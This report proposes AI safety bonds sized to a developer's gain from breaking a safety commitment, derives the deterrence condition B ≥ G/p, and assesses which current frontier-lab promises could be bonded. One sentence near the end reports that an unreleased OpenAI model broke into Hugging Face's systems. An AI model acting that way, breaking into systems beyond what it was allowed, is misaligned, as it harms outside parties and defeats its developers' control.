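# Sizing an AI safety bond to the gain from breach rather than the harm

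## What a safety bond is and why one covering the full harm is out of reach

A safety bond is money or another asset that an AI developer sets aside and loses if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Mine operators and importers routinely post bonds to back their obligations. For AI developers, such bonds are still a proposal, meant to address a weakness in the safety promises they now make.

Suppose a company announces that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The promise is easy to keep until a rival releases a stronger model, customers start to leave, and each further week of testing means lost sales. Little besides the company's reputation then holds it to its word. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face this pressure constantly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*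 (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account "at a real competitive cost", and that it called for shared rules to keep cautious labs from falling behind. The chief executive of its competitor Anthropic calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks good example can counteract it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years all three of the top developers have either retreated from their safety promises or found a way past them.

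### What developers promise now

Most of these promises are in a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In these, a developer commits to applying certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The commitment can include delaying a release, as in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine specified when or how often the developer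 would run its tests, and eight included conditions for halting a release.

For a bond, the useful promises are process commitments, in which the developer undertakes to follow a procedure (to test, wait, secure or publish) and does not guarantee that no harm will occur. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has several. Here are three of them:

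- Anthropic will publish a Risk Report, an account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it has in place, every three to six months.
- It will send the report to at least one outside reviewer whenever the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need in order to judge the risk.
- About once a year it will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

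Someone with access to the company's records could usually answer yes or no to each of these. A promise about results is harder to check. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's leadership decides when that point has come, on the advice of an internal group, and an outsider who disagreed could argue about it for years.

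Developers also seem more willing to bind themselves to procedures. Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is convenient for Anthropic and open to doubt. But under this policy, the promises that don't depend on competitors are largely about reporting, review and testing, and those are the promises a bond could back.

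### How a mine operator's bond works

The reclamation bond for surface coal mining in the United States is a familiar model for a safety bond. A coal company that strips a hillside is supposed to restore the land afterwards, when the coal is gone and the company may no longer exist. Since 1977 federal law has therefore required the company to post a bond before it gets its permit. It can put up cash or a bank's letter of credit, or it can pay a surety, a firm that guarantees the money for a fee. The mining regulator holds the bond and releases it in stages as the company regrades and replants the land. If the company walks away or goes bankrupt before the work is done, the regulator declares the bond forfeit and uses the money to hire a contractor to finish the job.

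Bankruptcy is no escape, because the company gave up control of the money, or found a solvent guarantor, before it started digging.

The parts of a bond carry over to AI fairly easily. The developer posts the money, and a regulator or an independent escrow agent holds it. The developer forfeits it if it is shown to have committed a breach, meaning a failure to follow the promised procedure. Who should receive the money is less obvious, because a skipped safety test leaves no site to restore. It might go to a public fund or to safety research, and either would preserve the deterrent as long as the developer doesn't get the money back.

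The mining method of setting a bond's amount does not work for AI, because companies could not afford a bond that covers the full harm. A mining regulator sizes the bond to the harm, setting it at roughly what it would cost the regulator to restore the land. This makes sense for mines because engineers can estimate what it costs to move earth, and that cost is usually modest beside the value of the coal. Even so, regulators have sometimes guessed too low and left the public to pay the difference.

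### Harm beyond anyone's means

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that costs $500 million and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. A developer that considers only its own finances will still turn it down, because it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $50 million.

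Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It cannot pay the full damages that a court could order, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, links this to inefficiently low levels of care, as in the example. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

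A bond equal to the harm would solve this in principle, since the developer would have the whole trillion at stake, but the developer would first have to come up with the trillion. Requiring payment in advance stops a company from spending or hiding its assets but does not increase them.

Published dollar estimates of the harm (H) from an AI catastrophe are scarce, and most available figures are thresholds or comparisons. At the low end, a model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) counts an event as catastrophic if it causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so the thresholds for deaths and property damage are roughly equivalent. At the same value per death, the million deaths in Noema's scenario would come to more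 than $10 trillion. Anthropic considers biological and chemical weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, counting lost output and damage to health.

The candidate values for H run from $1 billion to well over $10 trillion, a factor of more than ten thousand. That spread alone would make a bond sized to the harm hard to write, because nobody could defend one figure in the range over another.

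Developers' resources fall far short of the $10 trillion case. In 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of $40 billion, then the largest any private technology company had raised. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and is among the most profitable companies in the world, reported net income of about $100 billion for 2024. It would take roughly a hundred years of such profits to cover $10 trillion. Balance sheets have grown since, but not a hundredfold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether frontier companies are judgment-proof against damages of about $20 billion, a figure it uses because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of it. It is uncertain whether a given developer could survive a $20 billion judgment, but none could survive one of $10 trillion.

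Coal companies pay a surety to back their bonds, but an AI developer could not do the same for a bond covering the full harm. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

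A regulator who insisted on a bond covering the full harm would in effect prohibit frontier AI. Some people want that, but they would do better to propose a prohibition openly. If the regulator instead cut the bond to what the developer could afford, the amount would no longer depend on the harm and would need another justification.

### Bonding the procedure

This report examines a proposal that a developer should post a bond on a process commitment and lose it for a breach, whether or not anyone is harmed. The bond only needs to be large enough that a breach costs the developer more, on average, than it gains. This gain from breach (G) may be far smaller than the harm (H).

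Suppose a developer promises not to release a finished model until an outside evaluator has tested it for six weeks, and places money in escrow as a bond. If it releases the model on day 20, it forfeits the money, even if the model proves harmless. If it releases the model on day 43 and a catastrophe follows, it gets the money back, and the victims have to rely on ordinary liability law. The developer gets its money back in the second case because the bond secures only the test, though many people will find this perverse. The bond can reduce the risk only as far as six weeks of testing would, so even a large bond does not help if the test is worthless.

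Sizing this bond requires an estimate of what six weeks are worth to the developer, in earlier sales and in position against its rivals, but not of what a pandemic costs. Six weeks may be worth a great deal. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay in training is not the same as a delay in release, and a chief executive has reason to stress the sacrifice, but developers evidently think six weeks are worth competing for.

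The outside evaluator is realistic too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, so requiring six weeks of outside scrutiny would not be unusual.

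### Who has proposed bonds for AI

Web searches in December 2026 found no AI developer that has posted a safety bond. They found a number of financial assurance schemes, which make sure money is available if something goes wrong. Nearly all of these take effect after harm or charge for risk in advance, rather than penalising a broken promise.

The closest proposal in name is the catastrophe bond, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors, rather than the developer, put up the collateral. The developer pays them a yearly return, and if a defined disaster occurs, their money funds the payouts. The proposal puts the developer's payment at 10 to 14 percent of the collateral a year, which covers an expected loss of 2 percent plus a premium of four to six times that. Five large developers paying about $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500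 million of cover, and the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is one two-thousandth of $10 trillion. The scheme does reward good conduct with a lower rate for developers that score better on an independent safety index. But a developer that skipped a promised test would face, at worst, a higher rate, because the collateral belongs to the investors.

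Other proposals rely on insurance and liability. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory disaster insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. A developer would owe the fee however carefully it behaved afterwards. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes an approach borrowed from nuclear power, in which developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond one company's ability to pay, which would also give them a reason to watch each other. The Future of Life Institute would also impose liability without proof of fault, and its summary of the bill contains no bond requirement.

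California has come closest to penalising the breach itself. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, without having to show that anyone was hurt. But the developer posts nothing in advance, and the law limits the penalty to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). That limit applies to each violation, regardless of how much the developer stood to gain.

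## Choosing the measure: the gain from breach or the harm

A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for a violation, deters a developer only from breaches worth less than $1 million to it. Releasing a leading model six weeks early is almost certainly worth more. The amount needed to deter an early release depends on how much better off the developer can expect to be if it breaks its promise than if it keeps it.

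### The deterrence condition

The developer in the earlier example had $10 billion in assets and turned down a $500 million precaution, even though it would have halved the 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose the precaution is the six-week outside test and the $500 million is mostly lost sales. Skipping the test would make the developer $500 million better off, which is its gain from breach (G).

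Let V be what the developer expects to earn from the model if it waits the full six weeks. It then gets its bond back, so it ends up with

V

If it releases the model early, it earns V + G but risks losing the bond (B). The chance of forfeiture (p) is the probability that someone detects the breach, proves it and takes the bond. On average, then, the developer ends up with

V + G − pB

It does at least as well by waiting if

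V ≥ V + G − pB

V appears on both sides and cancels. Moving pB to the left gives

pB ≥ G

and dividing by p gives the smallest bond that works:

B ≥ G / p

Under this deterrence condition, if p is 0.8, the bond for the six-week test must be at least $500 million divided by 0.8, or $625 million. At exactly that amount the developer is indifferent between complying and breaching, so a regulator would set the bond a little higher.

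These lines omit the harm (H) because it falls on other people, and a developer that considers only its own finances leaves it out of both sides of the comparison. The bond would be $625 million whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

The developer bears a small part of the harm, since skipping the test adds $50 million to its own expected loss. Counting that would lower the effective gain to $450 million and the bond to about $563 million. Ignoring it is simpler and errs on the side of a larger bond.

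### What the condition assumes

The derivation depends on four premises:

- The developer weighs money. It compares two expected sums and chooses the larger. A developer that dislikes risk would need less deterring, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out for fines. One whose leaders believe that they must beat a rival for the good of humanity might need far more, or might not respond to money at all.
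- Someone can prove the breach. A calendar shows whether a release came before day 42. Whether the developer cooperated fully with the evaluator is harder to establish.
- Forfeiture is certain enough. The bond must be 1.25 times the gain if p is 0.8, twice the gain if p is 0.5, and ten times the gain if p is 0.1. In the last case the bond for the six-week test would be $5 billion, half of everything the developer owns.
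- The commitment is worth keeping. A large enough bond will make a developer follow a useless procedure as faithfully as a good one.

Inspection alone does not make forfeiture certain. In *Corruption Lecture*, Olken describes his field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. Officials in some villages learned that the government would definitely audit them, when the usual chance was 4 percent. About 19 percent of road spending still went missing in those villages, compared with 28 percent elsewhere. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural lapses, such as missing receipts, that would not support a criminal charge. So p has to be the chance of losing the bond, which may be well below the chance of an inspection.

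Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their own relatives, something the auditors did not check. A developer whose bond covers only one test might similarly cut back on other precautions.

### The same precaution under four rules

A bond can be much smaller than the harm and still give a company enough reason to take a precaution. For example, a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The accident would do $100 million of harm, so the precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm and the company ought to take it. A company that weighs only its own expected costs will take it if an accident would cost the company more than $20 million, because cutting the chance of that loss by 5 percentage points saves more than $1 million on average.

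If a regulator sizes the bond to the harm, as with a mine, the bond is $100 million, the same as full damages after an accident.

Suppose instead that there is no bond and the company is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any accident it causes, even if it was careful. A company with less than $100 million can lose only its assets. The precaution lowers the chance of that loss from 10 percent to 5 percent, so it saves the company 5 percent of its assets on average. This covers the precaution's $1 million cost only if the company has at least $20 million in assets.

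Under a negligence rule, the company pays for an accident it caused only if it failed to take the precaution. Taking the precaution now removes the whole 10 percent chance that the company loses its assets, so $10 million is enough.

Suppose the company loses its bond for skipping the precaution, whether or not an accident follows. If the probability p of losing the bond after skipping is 0.8, a bond of $1.25 million carries an expected loss of $1 million, which is just enough to offset the gain from skipping.

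The AI developer's six-week test works the same way, with larger numbers:

| What the company must have at stake | Precaution costing $1 million | Six-week test costing $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| A bond equal to the harm | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Assets, if it pays after any accident | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Assets, if it pays only after a negligent accident | $10 million | $50 billion |
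| A bond lost on breach, with p of 0.8 | $1.25 million | $625 million |

The developer owns $10 billion, so it could pay only the last amount. A negligence rule would give it a stronger reason to test than strict liability would, but still not a strong enough one.

The drop from $10 million to $1.25 million comes entirely from penalizing the breach without waiting for an accident. The negligence figure holds only if a court always identifies a negligent company. If it did so only 80 percent of the time, the company would need $12.5 million, ten times the bond, because only one careless company in ten has an accident. For the AI developer the ratio is a hundred to one. The rarer the disaster, the more a bond on the procedure reduces the sum required, so the approach is especially suited to catastrophic risks.

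*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the standard economic treatment of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause, shows how their behaviour differs under strict liability and negligence. In its model, an injurer chooses how much care to take, and each further unit of care reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before. The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. According to Proposition 1, injurers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care then increases gradually with assets. Under negligence, poor injurers are just as careless, but those whose assets reach a certain level, still below the full harm, take the efficient level of care, while strict liability still produces too little care at that level of assets.

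Shavell explains that under negligence an injurer can escape liability completely by taking proper care, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. If the precaution removed the risk entirely, the two rules would require the same assets in the example above, since a careful company would never have an accident to pay for. Like negligence, a bond on a procedure distinguishes sharply between compliance and breach, but Shavell's negligent injurer pays only if an accident happens.

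### Compensation for victims

A bond of $1.25 million would do very little for people who have suffered $100 million of harm, and they would get nothing from it if the company had followed the procedure. Many people will see this as a decisive objection, because a mine operator's bond pays for restoring the land.

But deterring carelessness and compensating victims are separate problems, and Shavell treats them that way. For compensation, he suggests insurance bought by potential victims, a public fund, or requirements that injurers carry insurance or hold minimum assets. He warns that compulsory insurance can make injurers less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. In his example, a utility with $200 million of its own must insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. Because the insurer would pay for accidents, the utility might do without better training or more frequent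 inspections. In such cases, covering victims directly may be a better way to compensate them.

A safety bond would fit alongside such a fund because it gives the developer a reason to take care that doesn't depend on what an insurer observes. It would not make the fund easier to finance. No arrangement yet proposed would fully compensate the victims of a $10 trillion disaster, so the bond's failure to do so is a poor reason to prefer another arrangement.

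One practical consequence of the objection is that money a developer forfeits to a research programme is no longer available to people it later injures. With a $625 million bond and a developer worth $10 billion, that could matter in a moderately large accident. The rules could deal with this by holding forfeited money for some years and giving victims first claim on it.

### Bonds for officials and employees

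Economists worked out how to size a bond to temptation long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is about police and other officials who might take bribes. In Olken's summary of the argument, an official who takes a bribe has a chance p of getting caught, in which case he loses the job and has to work elsewhere at the ordinary wage. Otherwise he keeps both the job and the bribe. To keep him honest, the job must pay more than he could earn elsewhere by at least the bribe multiplied by (1 − p)/p. With a $1,000 bribe and p of 0.8, that is $250.

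Paying officials extra is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for the same $250. The official gets the money back through the higher wage as long as he stays honest. In effect he has posted a bond, and its size depends on the bribe he might take, not on the damage a corrupt police force does to a city.

Their factor of (1 − p)/p is smaller than the 1/p in the deterrence condition because in their model an official who is caught loses the bribe as part of his punishment. A developer that releases its model on day 20 and loses its bond on day 60 keeps the sales and customers it gained in between, so 1/p is the right factor. If a regulator could withdraw the model quickly enough to wipe out the gain, the bond for the six-week test could fall from $625 million to $125 million. But it would be unwise to count on this, because customers who have switched don't all switch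 back.

Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986), in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, derived the 1/p version for employees. A worker posts a bond and then decides whether to shirk. The worker gains from shirking whether or not the employer finds out. With the wage at the market rate, the smallest bond that prevents shirking is that gain divided by p, the chance of detection. The formula does not include the employer's loss from shirking.

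The harm from a breach can be far larger than the gain. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) mentions the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, where control room staff habitually fell asleep on duty. The plant faced a closure of more than 20 months, with replacement power costing its owners about $14 million a month, or more than $280 million in all. The operators gained only some sleep, so a bond large enough to keep them awake would have been a tiny fraction of the loss, provided that someone checked the control room often enough.

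Yet employers rarely ask for bonds. In 1986 the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for their course, and Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, note that this was unusual enough to make the newspapers. If bonds work so well in theory, their rarity needs explaining, and some of the explanations might also apply to AI developers.

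Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations for why employers don't ask workers to post bonds. Workers may not have the money, but most have some, and employers don't ask for even that. An employer that holds a bond has a motive to accuse an honest worker and keep the money. Harsh penalties hurt morale, and the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts. Dickens and colleagues found the morale and legal explanations the most plausible.

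Morale is probably a minor concern for a large company dealing with a regulator, but the legal restriction could be an obstacle. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that fixes a payment far above any reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach. A developer that forfeited $625 million over an early release that harmed nobody would certainly challenge the forfeiture on this basis. A bond required by statute would be less open to this challenge than one based on a private contract.

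The risk that the bond's holder will abuse it is a reason to size the bond to the gain from breach, the smaller of the two measures. Giving forfeited money to a third party, as baseball teams do with players' fines, removes the most obvious motive for a false accusation. But Dickens and colleagues point out that the holder can still use the threat of forfeiture to extract favours. An official could extract more with a larger bond, and a bond equal to the harm from a catastrophe would give whoever controlled it power over the company's existence.

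Some evidence suggests that people with more to lose behave better, at least when someone is checking. In 1996 the city of Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in hospital purchasing. Di Tella and Schargrodsky, whose results Olken reproduces, found that the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 percent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10 percent below their original level after monitoring eased. Purchasing officers who earned more than they could elsewhere had more to lose by getting caught. The researchers found no sign that higher pay reduced corruption until they accounted for the changes in monitoring. Once they did, higher pay was associated with lower prices, but the relationship was clear only in the later, less intense phase.

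This fits a condition that multiplies p by B. The amount an official could lose doesn't matter if nobody checks, and a modest loss is enough if detection is nearly certain. Hospital purchasing officers are very different from AI companies, so the study supports the form of the condition but not any particular amounts.

### The smallest liability that deters

Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, apply the same formula to accident law. They propose that an injurer pay what it gained by not taking a precaution, divided by the probability of liability. This is the smallest payment that gives injurers efficient incentives for care.

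In the $1 million example, a careless company becomes liable only if it has an accident, which has a probability of 10 percent. Under Cooter and Porat's formula, it would therefore owe $1 million divided by 0.1, or $10 million, instead of the $100 million the victims lost. Assets of $10 million were also enough under the negligence rule, because a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million outweighs a certain saving of $1 million. The safety bond uses the same formula but replaces the 10 percent chance of an accident with the 80 percent chance of forfeiture.

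Measuring a penalty by the wrongdoer's gain is less novel for a broken promise than for an accident. *Disgorgement for Accidents* (2014), the earlier version of Cooter and Porat's paper, explains that courts ordinarily award accident victims their loss, but set damages for an intentional wrong equal to the injurer's gain. A company that releases a model on day 20, knowing it promised to wait until day 42, has acted deliberately.

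Sizing the bond to the gain requires different information from sizing it to the harm, though not necessarily better information. Cooter and Porat find that some errors distort the incentive to take care under ordinary damages but not under their measure, while others do the reverse. For AI catastrophes, the gain is easier to estimate than the harm, since plausible values of H differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The gain from six weeks is still hard to estimate, but the developer's own sales forecasts provide a starting point.

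### A price or a prohibition

A bond sized to the gain is designed to stop every breach, including the occasional one that would do more good than harm. Suppose that in an emergency, early release would be worth $2 billion to the developer, all of it from customers who badly need the model, and would add $200 million to the expected harm. A developer charged for that added harm would release the model, pay the $200 million, and leave society $1.8 billion better off. A regulator who sized a bond to the gain would set it at $2.5 billion and prevent the release.

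Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, calls the first kind of payment a price and the second a sanction. A price is money people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Someone who faces a price can weigh it against the benefit. A sanction makes the cost jump as soon as a person crosses the line, usually by enough that few people find it worth crossing.

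The choice between sanctions and prices depends on what officials know. A 1985 summary in *Regulation*, a journal then published by the American Enterprise Institute, gives the rule from Cooter's article. Officials should use sanctions if they know what behaviour is best in general but cannot measure the harm in particular cases. If they can measure the harm but don't know what behaviour is best, they should set a price and let people decide for themselves.

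Nobody can measure the harm well enough to set a price for skipping a safety test. In the running example, skipping the test raises the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, which is itself an invented figure. The price would be $5 million if the harm, H, were $1 billion, and $50 billion if H were $10 trillion.

Officials may still not know what behaviour is best, and Cooter's rule also depends on that. Someone has to decide whether outside testing is worth the delay, and whether six weeks is better than two or twenty. Polinsky and Shavell call this a general disadvantage of rules based on fault. Under strict liability the authority needs to know only the harm, but under a fault rule it must determine the right standard and whether the injurer met it.

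Sizing the bond to the gain makes its amount independent of the harm, H, which leaves H to be considered when choosing the procedure. A rough estimate may be enough for that. If waiting for a test costs society $500 million, the test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 20,000. For a $1 billion disaster, it would have to lower the chance by 50 percentage points, which no test is likely to do. A regulator who takes the larger disasters seriously can therefore justify the test without settling on a figure for H, but still needs some reason to think that the test works.

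Cooter's distinction also implies that a regulator will achieve more by improving the test than by adding another $100 million to a bond already comfortably above G/p. Most people are nowhere near the point of crossing the line, so moderate changes in a sanction have little effect on them, while moving the line changes what they do.

Below G/p, however, the bond abruptly stops deterring breach. If the regulator sets it at $600 million instead of $625 million, the developer's expected loss is $480 million and its gain is $500 million, so it skips the whole test. The bond then acts as a price, and that price is unrelated to the harm. The developer would also skip the test in the emergency if the bond were already fixed at $625 million, though that result would be good only by luck.

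It is therefore safer to set the bond too high than too low. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with a harm of $1,000, a precaution that costs $700 and a 25 percent chance of detection. A fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection would be $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 has an expected value of more than $700 and is enough to make people take the precaution. Higher fines don't deter lawful conduct as long as the authorities don't punish compliant people by mistake, because people can avoid the fines by complying.

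The rules could let a developer apply for permission to release early in an emergency. Someone who doesn't stand to make $2 billion from the release would then decide.

### How much risky activity remains

A developer that tests every model for six weeks gets every bond back, however many models it releases. In the running example, each tested model still has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, or $5 billion of expected harm, and the developer pays for none of it. Tying up the $625 million bond for six weeks would hardly slow the developer down, since it costs about $7 million at 10 percent a year.

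Shavell identified this problem in safety regulation generally. Because "injurers need merely adhere to regulations", they don't pay for the harm that remains, and too many of them take up the activity. Cooter and Porat concede that the smaller damages they propose typically lead to more activity by injurers than full compensation would.

The precaution in the earlier example costs $1 million and leaves a 5 percent chance of $100 million in harm. If the activity earns the company $3 million before it pays for the precaution, society would be better off without the activity, because the precaution and the remaining expected harm together cost $6 million. With a bond in place, the company takes the precaution, makes $2 million and continues the activity. Under strict liability, a company that could pay the full $100 million would stay out, because its expected damages would be $5 million.

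A judgment-proof company with assets of $10 million would pay at most $1 million on average under strict liability, so it would go ahead without taking the precaution. The bond at least gets the company to take the precaution. It restrains activity only slightly less than liability limited to what developers could pay.

A bond equal to the harm would reduce activity by excluding everyone who could not post it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined a closely related rule that bars people from a risky activity unless they have a certain level of assets. He found that the best requirement is always lower than the harm, even assuming that the state cannot observe how much care people take and so cannot regulate it directly. People whose assets are only slightly below the harm already have nearly the right incentives to take care, so admitting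 them does almost no damage, while excluding them loses some worthwhile activity. A safety bond works only if the state can observe the important precautions, and in that case there is even less reason to require assets equal to the harm.

A better way to limit the activity is to charge for it separately, as Trout's proposed fee on large training runs would. The fee would do little to make a developer careful with any particular model, but it would make each additional model more expensive. It would still have to be based on an uncertain estimate of the expected harm. But an error in the fee would not weaken the deterrent against skipping the test, because the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it kept its promise.

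## Writing a commitment whose breach can be proved before any harm

A developer loses its bond only if someone can prove a breach, and vague wording makes that unlikely. If a developer promises "thorough outside testing" and releases its model on day 20, its lawyers will argue that the testing was thorough. A promise not to release before day 42 would leave them little to dispute.

### What a bond requires of a promise

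A promise can support a bond if it specifies an act and a date, names someone to check, produces a record, and leaves the verdict to someone the developer does not control. Developers' current promises usually lack at least one of these.

A breach of a promise to disclose is harder to prove if the promise sets no deadline. At the Seoul summit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined other developers in promising to disclose its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) found no published safety testing for the model. The report was plainly missing, but proving a breach would have been harder, because the Seoul promise set no deadline for any particular model and xAI did publish a model card, a summary of test results, the following month.

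OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not name a checker. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants outside testing, it will arrange the testing "when available and feasible". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is more specific. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. They also should not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for all their revenue. A bond agreement could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

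The record has to show which version of the model the checker tested. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Early access gives evaluators more time, but the developer may keep training the model afterwards and release a version they never tested.

Developers also tend to make the final judgment themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

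A fixed waiting period is the easiest promise to bond, because the release date is public. A promise of outside testing can also be bonded if the agreement names the tester and the model, as can a promise to publish a report by a set date. Promises of "adequate" or "acceptable" safeguards are unsuitable because they depend on judgment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, requires an "acceptable level" of remaining risk, and Google admits in it that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

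A developer also cannot breach an aspiration. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star".

The table sorts some current promises. One is from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

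| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Fit for a bond? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates | Yes |
| OpenAI will publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Dates of the change and of its publication | Yes, if an outsider can see when the change took effect |
| Google will assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first outside release | Dated internal records | Yes, if an outsider can inspect the records |
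| Anthropic will get outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | A missing review | Only if an outsider decides which reports qualify |
| OpenAI will arrange outside testing "when available and feasible" | None | No |
| Google will reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" | None | No |

A developer that has made a precise promise may still find a way out of it.

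### Rewriting the policy

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise and moved the strictest measures to Anthropic's list of recommendations for the whole industry.

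Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

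The last reason is serious, because nobody gains from a promise that can't be kept. Anthropic also says it chose not to define the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy. But a company's view of what is possible depends partly on what it is willing to pay, and here Anthropic both wanted relief from its commitment and granted it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

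Anthropic credits its old promise to pause with pushing the company to develop filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content. But a bond on that promise would have been worth little if Anthropic could cancel the promise and take the money back.

This clause would prevent that:

> The developer may not weaken this commitment after posting the bond unless an independent panel approves the change first. Releasing the model in reliance on an unapproved change is a breach. The developer may add to its duties at any time.

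The last sentence protects developers that want to make their safety rules stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards. If every revision were a breach, rewriting the framework would have put any bond OpenAI had posted at risk.

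The clause works badly when a developer has a good reason to loosen a rule. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change may well have improved safety, but under the clause Anthropic would have had to keep the three-month interval until the panel agreed.

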